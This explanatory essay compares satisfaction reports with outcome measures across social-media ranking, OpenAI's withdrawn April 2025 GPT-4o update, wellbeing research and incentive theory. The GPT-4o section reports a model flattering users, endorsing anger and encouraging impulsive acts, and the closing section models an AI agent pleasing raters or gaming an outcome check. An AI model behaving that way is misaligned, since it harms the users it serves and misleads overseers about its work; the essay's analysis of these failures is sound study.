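Surveys also had problems, because loyal fans rate their favourite stars highly. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that a channel which critics accused of promoting white supremacy had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos. Other viewers organise dislike campaigns. YouTube accepts that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it also uses trained human evaluators for news and information, and doctors for health. Their judgements can overrule satisfaction, so YouTube's system combines viewers' later choices, satisfaction reports and expert judgement.

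YouTube still describes satisfaction as its aim. Search Engine Journal quotes Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". According to PPC Land, he also said that the weights vary by person and device, such as time counting for more on a television and likes for more on a phone. The Mozilla Foundation, a critic of the company, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. Outsiders cannot settle this because YouTube does not publish the weights.

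### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour posts from friends and family. He argued that watching videos or reading news was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018). Axios reported that Facebook would stop measuring success by time spent and look at engagement such as comments. Zuckerberg expected time on the site and some kinds of engagement to fall, but he expected the remaining time to be more valuable and better for wellbeing.

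The company had another reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, used a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. The points did not depend on whether the comments were kind. Before the multipliers, a family photo with 100 likes and three long comments would score 190, while an insulting post with 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 long comments would score 1,020.

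Facebook began weighting emoji reactions at five times a like in 2017, according to Merril and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises that headline for singling out anger, since the five points applied to all the new emojis, including "love" and "haha". Facebook's researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the company eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

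As Facebook expected, time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But data scientists warned that the change also rewarded outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". One Polish political party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change.

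Facebook's surveys had mixed results. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the summer of 2018 many users felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison from the same year, in which the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A decline over time could have had other causes, such as that year's bad publicity, so the comparison is better evidence about the ranking. Another internal survey, of 100,000 people, measured general wellbeing, the benefit Zuckerberg had promised, and found no difference between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

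However, such comparisons miss part of the effect, because people who kept the old ranking still read posts by publishers and parties who were writing for the new one. If a party posts more attacks, both groups see them, and the harm cancels out when researchers compare the groups. Peretti's complaint and the Polish party's estimate are only anecdotes from people with an interest in the ranking, but they concern the effect that the experiment could not detect.

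Facebook staff proposed fixes, including no longer boosting posts that the system expected long chains of users to reshare. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo. Facebook had introduced MSI (meaningful social interactions) as a proxy for valuable time, but was now prepared to reject a change that might have made users' time more valuable if it materially lowered MSI.

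Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed, and a vice president of engineering said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. Both claims may be true, but neither is evidence that MSI measured what the company had hoped.

### Findings that recur across companies

Cunningham and colleagues drew on public evidence and a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Many of the findings resemble those from YouTube and Facebook. However, the companies keep much of the underlying data private, and the researchers themselves favour wider use of surveys and quality measures.

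Ranking posts by predicted engagement does increase the time people spend on a platform. In 2020, researchers gave some users mostly chronological feeds. Over three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Their Facebook feeds also contained 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources, because the usual ranking filtered for quality as well as predicting engagement. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline for what users would see without manipulation.

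Quality measures often reduce engagement at first and raise it later. Facebook removed some of them, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, for a random group of users. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others after a month, but were less active than others after two years.

Changes in ranking usually alter broad measures of benefit, such as wellbeing or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. Narrow questions are more useful. For example, platforms found that they could reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but that it was very hard to raise teenagers' general wellbeing.

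Few people change their settings, so leaving a setting alone reveals little about what someone wants, and the same feature can look unwanted or popular depending on its default. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were visible by default, but 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default.

Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on wording. People seldom give less than 4 out of 5 when asked if something was worth their time, so one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms sometimes try different questions until the answers to one agree with a quality measure they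 already have. Those answers can make an unpopular decision to demote some posts look like the users' choice. But because the platform chose the question for its agreement with the quality measure, that agreement is not an independent check on the measure.

### Ranking trained on survey answers

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers makes people more likely to return, but Meta, which owns Facebook, has since published some.

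Meta (2026) asked randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well a video matched their interests. When its earlier rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4% under the earlier rules. Meta then used the model's predictions to promote or demote videos in a test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%.

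The rise in survey ratings is the least surprising of these results, because the company had trained the system to raise them. The fall in rule violations is better evidence of improvement, because the model was not trained to reduce them, but the fall was small. Meta also reports better user retention but gives no figure.

In *Retentive Relevance*, a second Meta team, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries and tested whether the answer helped predict whether the person would return the next day.

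| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other records | 78.0% |
| Plus: was the video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Plus: does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Plus: how likely are you to return for more like it? | 83.0% |

Only the last question helped significantly. When Meta used predicted answers to it in ranking for 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03% (interval 0.004% to 0.056%), and reports of objectionable content fell by about 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that these short tests do not show that users benefit in the long run.

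The comparison shows which question best predicts whether people return, which is what Meta wants. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time added nothing to the prediction, but this does not make it a worse measure of benefit. It may be a better one if people often return to things that were not worth their time, as the students who wished TikTok did not exist seem to have done. The question about interests also failed to predict whether a person returned, yet ranking by it seemed to improve retention in Meta's other test. As with tumours and survival, what predicts an outcome for one person can differ from what changes it when an organisation acts.

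Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, asks viewers the most direct question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this one-tap survey, in which viewers can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The survey appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people respond, so Kuaishou gets fewer than 100 answers per million views. It appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses people who skip quickly, whereas Meta's survey of intentions to return included skipped videos.

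Kuaishou built a separate part of its model for the survey answers so that the huge amount of viewing data would not swamp them. Li and colleagues checked that the answers were valid by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. This is limited support, because they had introduced the survey on the grounds that such behaviour is a noisy sign of satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which adds a correction to the Kuaishou method, reports gains in a seven-day test on "user satisfaction metrics" that include time in the app, number of videos viewed and likes. The survey was meant to improve on measures of this kind.

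### What Twitter users said they wanted

The company studies don't show how a feed would change if it followed people's stated preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined this from outside Twitter in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

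The engagement feed contained angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Reading its tweets left people feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17. Users wanted to see its tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06, and for political tweets they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so the ranking that increased time spent was not the one whose political tweets users said they preferred.

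Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so the feed was also more one-sided. If benefit includes knowing what opponents think, stated preferences were also a partly wrong measure of benefit.

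When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-break adds a judgement about what is good for society to what users say they want.

The third feed was an exploratory analysis that drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which engagement ranking had already picked. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit looked at each feed at one moment, so it cannot show whether the feelings lasted. Experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on polarisation.

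### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers face a similar choice of signals. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, or ways of scoring an answer. Before releasing an update, it runs automatic tests of ability and behaviour, has experienced staff talk to the new version, checks safety, and compares the new and old versions in a live test with a small group of users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI put a GPT-4o update through this process in April 2025 and still had to withdraw it.

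The update changed how the model used memory, newer data and user feedback, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company did not publish the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses to an honest one by 1 point on the main signal and beats it by 2 points on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer leads by

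2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Training favours the honest answer until user ratings make up a third of the total, and then favours the flattering one. A modest increase in their weight could therefore reverse what the model learns.

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and users in the live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the new version.

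The release began on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. Besides complimenting people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

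OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". The testers' unease was a better guide than the live test in this case, but one case is not enough to conclude that it usually is. Staff may often feel that a new version is slightly off when nothing is wrong, and OpenAI did not report how often that happens. The live test also failed for a specific reason. It measured whether people liked the answers, and a person whose anger the chatbot had endorsed might well have liked them.

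The account comes entirely from OpenAI, which published it a week after the release, and outsiders cannot check how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The account fits the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues. But if most of the flattery was there before preference training, as in the models that Yang and colleagues studied, removing the new signal might not have been enough to stop it.

### What AI developers say they optimise

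After the withdrawal, OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy to its release tests and treat personality, deception and fabrication as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when live tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and fuller notes on what each update changes.

OpenAI kept user ratings. It described its reward signals as covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for the model's behaviour, and liked by users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

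Anthropic's researchers have described a different mixture of aims for Claude, but having more aims does not guarantee that training will penalise a particular fault. For example, the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not discourage answers that made judgements for the user.

Long-term satisfaction should be a better signal where people find out what happened, as the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues did, but it will help less where they never find out. A user who had kept a false belief could be just as satisfied when surveyed a month later, and would count as a success in a measure of who returns.

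## Which to trust when reports and outcomes disagree

A video platform will sometimes find that viewers' ratings of its health videos, their return visits and doctors' assessments of the videos disagree. Deciding which to trust is partly a question of evidence, such as whether viewers could have known that a video was wrong. It also depends on what makes a person better off, which philosophers have long debated.

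### Whose judgement counts

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and have the most to gain or lose. He thought that when society overrules people for their own good, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. On this view, an outside measure always reflects somebody else's idea of what matters. For example, a surgeon may count complications when the patient mainly wants to be able to climb the stairs.

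Mill defended people's right to decide, but someone with that right can still be mistaken about the facts. He allowed a passer-by to pull a person back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time for a warning, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, he thought the passer-by should warn the person and let them choose. Mill's argument similarly supports telling an investor about a fee they have never noticed, but it gives little reason to treat their earlier satisfaction as proof of a good deal.

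Other philosophers think that some things are good for people whatever they feel about them. Derek Parfit called these views objective-list theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His examples of good things included knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his bad things included being deceived. The best argument for such a list is that people can be content for the wrong reasons. Someone whose friends secretly despise them may sincerely report a very happy life, but few parents would want that life for their child. Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and expected many to refuse it because they want to do things as well as experience doing them. Amartya Sen argued that people who have endured hardship for years may learn to want little, so their contentment can hide the hardship.

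Schools follow something like this view when they test children's reading instead of asking whether they enjoyed the lessons. But someone has to write the list and decide how much each item counts, and experts may base those choices on their own tastes.

Informed-choice theories keep the person as judge but correct the facts they judge by. The economist John Harsanyi (1977) thought that the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm should count, rather than the ones they actually have. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues came close to this, because participants rated the advice again after learning whether the product suited them. But nobody can observe the choice a fully informed client would make about a pension thirty years ahead, so someone else has to guess it and can easily mistake their own preference for the client's.

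A fourth position is that no single measure should decide. In 2009, a commission set up by the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that governments collect both objective measures of wellbeing and people's own evaluations of their lives. The economist Timothy Bond told Medical Xpress (2019) that a single summary score is "really seductive" but usually not the best policy. An organisation that reports survival, pain and satisfaction separately can see which has fallen, whereas a combined score can hide a fall in one.

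When one version of a service does better on pain and the other on survival, a manager who measures the two separately still has to decide how much weight to give each. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, suggest getting the weights from the public. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed on several aspects of life, and estimated from the choices how much each aspect mattered. People put high weights on happiness and life satisfaction, but also on family, health, security, values and freedoms. With this method, people judge what matters but don't have to judge how well a particular doctor or adviser has delivered it.

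The four positions usually agree. A fitness tracker that does not exist is a bad purchase on all of them.

### How far reports of wellbeing can be trusted

Even someone who favours an objective list needs to know whether people's answers carry information. *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Wu, 2010) compared two rankings of American states. One came from 1.3 million people's answers about how satisfied they were with their lives, adjusted for income, age, work, marriage and similar factors. Economists had built the other from objective measures such as sunshine, commuting time, crime and air quality, with weights estimated from wages and house prices.

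The two measures had a correlation of 0.6, about the same as the correlation between one person's answers two weeks apart. New York came last on both. Some states ranked differently on the two, such as Hawaii, which was second on satisfaction but 38th on the other measure.

The result is good evidence that the answers are not random. It is less independent than it looks, because wages and house prices reflect where people choose to live, so the comparison is partly between what people say and what they pay for. The result is also based on averages for whole states, in which individual moods cancel out, and on scores that nobody was trying to raise.

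Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed individuals in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years to test whether satisfaction in one year predicted what people did in the next. People who were less satisfied with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital. The relationship held when the researchers compared each person with the same person in other years, so differences in how generously people rate do not explain it.

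In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score also predicted these events better than income, education, family size and other facts combined, though some of the margins were small. Two of the three failures concerned hospital visits, even though those facts included no medical information.

Kaiser and Oswald's evidence is strong for matters that people can see for themselves, such as whether they like their job. But leaving a job is the person's own decision, so a worker who does not know that the company pension is failing may report high satisfaction and also stay. The two measures would then agree, and both would miss the problem.

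### When stretching the scale reverses a ranking

Averaging people's answers assumes that each step on the scale is equally large and means the same to everyone, as the Happier Lives Institute explains in *The comparability of subjective scales*. Suppose clinics ask patients to choose from three answers, scored 0, 1 and 2. The step up to "very satisfied" might be bigger than the step up to "satisfied", so that the answers are really worth 0, 0.8 and 2.

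| | Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Very satisfied | Average, equal steps | Average, bigger top step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10 | 70 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Clinic B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

From the same patients' answers, clinic A scores higher if the steps on the scale are equal, and clinic B scores higher if the top step is more than a third larger than the bottom one.

Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem affects well-known research. They reversed the standard results in nine areas by stretching the happiness scale in ways they considered plausible. According to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, the nine include comparisons between countries and the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. Bond and Lang concluded that survey answers alone can almost never show which of two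 groups is happier on average.

But a result that could reverse under some stretch may still be safe if the stretch is extreme. The steps need not be exactly equal, so the question in *A Happy Probability* (2024), an essay on these scales, is how close to equal they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to measure this by asking people in Britain and the United States to move markers along a line to show how far apart the answers from 0 to 10 felt. They scored the unevenness from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average was 0.17. The clinics' ranking reverses at 0.14, so on this evidence it is not safe, although a scale with three answers may differ from one with eleven.

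Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated the results of 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Plausible stretching of the scale could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and about 60% could reverse if any stretching was allowed. Very precise results mostly kept their direction, but results that were only just statistically significant often did not. Comparisons of size, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, were unreliable even with mild stretching. A hospital with a large, precise rise in its score can therefore be fairly confident that satisfaction rose, but much less confident that it rose twice as much as last year.

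If one clinic had both more patients who were at least satisfied and more who were very satisfied, stretching the scale in the same way for everyone could not put it behind. Here, clinic A has more who are at least satisfied (90 against 70), but clinic B has more who are very satisfied (35 against 20), so this check doesn't settle which is ahead. Comparing medians (the middle patient's answer) is also safe from stretching, but the median is "satisfied" at both clinics.

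### Why two sound measures can correlate weakly

Questionnaires often show almost no relationship with behavioural tasks that are supposed to measure the same trait. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, empathy, emotional intelligence, willingness to take risks and creativity. They give two reasons for this other than poor self-knowledge.

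One is reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between people and not from error. It limits the correlation that a researcher can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the report × reliability of the task).

Many tasks that work well in experiments are unreliable in this sense because they affect people by similar amounts. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and nearly everyone is slower when the word GREEN appears in red. Suppose the delay averages 100 milliseconds, people's true delays have a standard deviation of 10, and the error in measuring one person's delay has a standard deviation of 20. The average delay is easy to detect, but the task's reliability is only 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.6, a perfect true correlation between task and questionnaire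 would appear as about 0.35, and a true correlation of 0.5 as about 0.17.

The other reason is that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. A task usually shows the best that someone can do for a few minutes in a laboratory, while in a questionnaire people report how they usually behave. Dang and colleagues cite research on people with manipulative or narcissistic personalities, who described themselves as lacking empathy but did no worse than others on reliable tests of it. They could apparently empathise but were not inclined to. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control, finding that poor measurement does not fully explain the gap between ratings and task results.

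A weak correlation between ratings and results is poor evidence that either measure is wrong. But whatever its cause, a weak correlation means that a manager cannot reliably predict a customer's outcome from their rating.

Randomised experiments can show a more serious conflict. In the Harvard physics classes, students on average scored higher on tests with group work but felt they had learned less. Random error in individual answers can blur a difference between two averages, but is very unlikely to produce two clear differences in opposite directions.

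### When people choose something other than happiness

Reports and choices can also disagree because people have aims besides happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 Americans imaginary decisions, such as choosing between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. For each decision, most people answered both which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

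The option people expected to make them happier matched the one they said they would choose 83% of the time. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of the students who expected a difference in happiness gave conflicting answers. But in larger decisions, the mismatches mostly went in one direction. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12% would choose the higher-paying job although they expected to be happier in the one with more sleep, and only 1% did the opposite. Among students choosing between a career that interested them and a more practical one, 35% would take the practical career although they expected to be happier in the other.

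People's own expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what they chose. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status explained part of the rest. These decisions were imaginary, but *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* found a similar gap between expected happiness and choice when 561 medical students made a real decision, ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train.

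These gaps might be mistakes. Students may overrate money or prestige and regret it later, though the experiments did not follow participants to find out. But UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that researchers may have misread what people want. A student who takes the practical career to support a parent is not trying to maximise happiness, so falling short of it is not a mistake. In Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues' *What Do People Want?* (2025), 3,358 online participants made over a million choices between 126 aspects of life. The results suggest that theories of wellbeing give too much weight to happiness and life satisfaction, and too little to family, financial security and health.

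Organisations that check satisfaction ratings against later choices may find that customers who said they were happy with one service switch to another. The rating may have been wrong, or the second service may offer something the rating didn't cover.

### Four questions to ask about a disagreement

Many apparent conflicts disappear once an analyst checks what each measure covers. Four questions help with this, and they work best in this order because the later ones are harder to answer.

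1. **Do both measure the same thing, over the same period, for the same people?** In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked people what they had been thinking of when they answered questions about their wellbeing. The parts of life, the length of time and the people they had in mind often differed from what researchers assume. If a patient rates this week's care and the hospital counts deaths over a year, both figures can be right.
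2. **Could the person observe the result?** This includes what would have happened otherwise. If not, the report is good evidence of how the person feels and poor evidence of the effect. The analyst can use the outcome, or show it to the person and ask again.
3. **Does the outcome leave out something the person values?** If so, the remedy is to measure the missing thing. Declaring the person mistaken would be premature.
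4. **How noisy is each?** Suppose that a change raises ratings by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5, and lowers task success by 6 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 9. The ratings are consistent with no change, so there is only one clear finding, and it is bad.

A conflict that survives all four questions is probably a real one.

### Pain relief

The patient's report is the outcome for pain, because pain has no physical unit and a doctor who thinks a patient should be hurting less has no better measure. If patients praise a treatment but their daily pain scores have not changed, the daily scores are the better guide to pain, because praise can reflect what people were told about the treatment, as it did with the mislabelled audiotapes.

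An analyst should trust patients' reports of how much pain they feel, but needs a control group to tell whether the treatment caused any improvement. Patients' reports are also not enough when the symptom is a sign of an underlying problem, as with the asthma patients who felt better after a sham treatment although their airways stayed narrow.

A pain score leaves out much that patients care about, such as staying alert enough to drive. One patient may prefer moderate pain and a clear head, while another may accept drowsiness for less pain, and neither is wrong. Asking about alertness as well would fill this gap.

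Noise is easier to deal with, because averaging repeated reports reduces it. If pain varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, the average of seven daily scores has a random error of about 10 ÷ √7 = 3.8 points, provided each day's score is unrelated to the others. Bad days tend to come together, so the real error will be larger, but a week's diary is still much less noisy than one answer in the clinic.

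### Investment returns

A client's rating of an adviser usually can't be compared directly with the return on the client's money, because the rating may follow one friendly meeting and the return builds up over decades. The client also can't see the long-term cost of a high fee, so on money the accounts deserve much more trust than the rating.

When a client's satisfaction conflicts with one year of poor returns, neither is strong evidence of the adviser's quality, because returns are so noisy. An analyst would learn more by comparing the adviser's fees, which are known in advance, with those of a similar low-cost fund.

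The third question favours the client. Returns don't measure peace of mind or time saved. The best way to find out what these are worth is to tell the client the full price, such as 127,000 over thirty years on an investment of 100,000, and ask again whether they are satisfied. A client who understands that figure and still wants the adviser has made a choice that Harsanyi and Mill would both respect, but a client who is shocked by it was satisfied only because the price was hidden.

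### Learning

The physics experiment does unusually well on the first question, because the reports and the test covered the same students and material on the same day. The students reported before seeing any results, so the test is the better measure of what they had learned. The Air Force calculus marks show how a test can fail on the first question, because a professor's effect on marks in the first course was a poor guide to the professor's effect on later courses. A university that cares about lasting knowledge should prefer the later marks to both the first exam and the ratings.

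Tests don't measure students' interest in the subject, which can matter even if learning is the only goal. Suppose an effortful course teaches each student who finishes 10% more than an easy one, but 15% of its students drop out and learn nothing, while everyone finishes the easy course. The effortful course then produces 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times as much learning in total. It produces more than the easy course only if fewer than about 9% drop out. A low rating can be a warning of dropouts even when students misjudge how much they have learned, so a university that sees one should count how many students leave.

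### What no measurement can settle

People who accept the same facts can still disagree, for example about how much weight to give the future. If the client who pays 127,000 over thirty years values money 2% less for each year of delay, the loss is equivalent to about 70,000 today. At 7% it is about 17,000, and a calm adviser may look cheap. A researcher can find out which rate a client uses, but no data show that a 35-year-old is wrong to care little about being 65.

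People can also disagree about the value of the truth. A sham operation might relieve pain only because the patient believes it is real. Someone who thinks benefit is a matter of feeling would count the relief as a success, while someone who considers honesty good in itself would say that the patient has lost something, even if the patient never finds out. A trial could measure the relief precisely without changing either person's mind.

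People also disagree about whose benefit counts. A viewer may accurately report being satisfied with a video that makes neighbours angrier with each other.

How much evidence it should take to overrule a report depends on which error is worse. Wrongly trusting an asthma patient who feels fine can be fatal, while an unnecessary breathing test takes only a few minutes, so a doctor should test on slight suspicion. An outsider who wrongly overrules someone's choice of career may deprive them of years of the life they wanted, so it is reasonable to leave the decision to them even when the evidence suggests that their choice will make them less happy.

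## What happens when the combined measure becomes the target

An organisation that cannot decide which measure to trust may reward both, scoring its staff or AI assistant on satisfaction plus an outcome check. Suppose an agent, such as a doctor, an adviser or an AI system, has 10 units of effort to divide between three activities, and only one of them, real help, benefits anyone.

| One unit of effort spent on | Satisfaction score | Outcome check | Sum | Benefit |
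|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real help | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Pleasing | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Gaming the check | 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for satisfaction puts all 10 units of effort into pleasing, and one rewarded only for the check puts all 10 into gaming, so replacing one measure with the other would not solve the problem. An agent rewarded for the sum would earn 20 points by helping, 15 by pleasing or 12 by gaming, so it puts all its effort into helping. The combined measure works because helping is the only activity that raises both measures.

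Now suppose the agent finds a better trick, and each unit of gaming adds 2.5 to the check. Gaming can now earn 25 points, so the agent puts all its effort into gaming. The combined metric rises from 20 to 25 while the benefit falls from 10 to 0, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Managers who kept the two measures separate would see satisfaction fall from 10 to 0 and the check jump from 10 to 25.

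Different weights can rescue the metric for a while. Give satisfaction a weight of w and the check a weight of 1 − w, and let g be what a unit of gaming adds to the check. A unit of help then earns 1, a unit of pleasing earns 1.5w, and a unit of gaming earns g(1 − w). Help earns the most if

1 − 1/g < w < 2/3.

When g is 1.2, any weight between 0.17 and 0.67 works. When g is 2.5, the weight has to be between 0.60 and 0.67, and when g reaches 3, no weight works. To choose a weight, the organisation would need to know how effective the trick has become, but people who have found a trick seldom report it.

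### Work that no measure covers

In this example, real help shows up on both measures, but much useful work shows up on neither. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what an employer should pay for when measures miss some of the work. In the model, an agent divides attention between several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measures of some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the agent work harder on it, but also draws attention away from the others. The main example is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

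Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. Suppose the job's value is the hours spent on careful work multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, the builder willingly works 6 hours and splits them evenly, as the owner asks, so the value is 3 × 3 = 9. With a bonus for speed, the builder works 10 hours, all on speed, so the value is 0 × 10 = 0. They prove that in such a case the owner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

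The proof holds only if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the tasks compete fully for the same attention, and the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. Under milder conditions, the best bonus may just be smaller. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task encourages both, and the employer should pay a larger one. A hospital might safely reward shorter waiting times if the same reorganisation also gave nurses more time with patients.

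Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with patterns in how firms pay people. When makers of electronic components found individual sales hard to measure, they tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. This evidence comes from observing firms, so something else about those firms could explain the pattern.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens to things people value when an optimiser's score leaves them out. In their example, a content platform values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The total benefit is the sum of all four, but the platform's score counts only revenue and engagement. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. From starting values chosen for illustration,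 the optimiser moves through these stages.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

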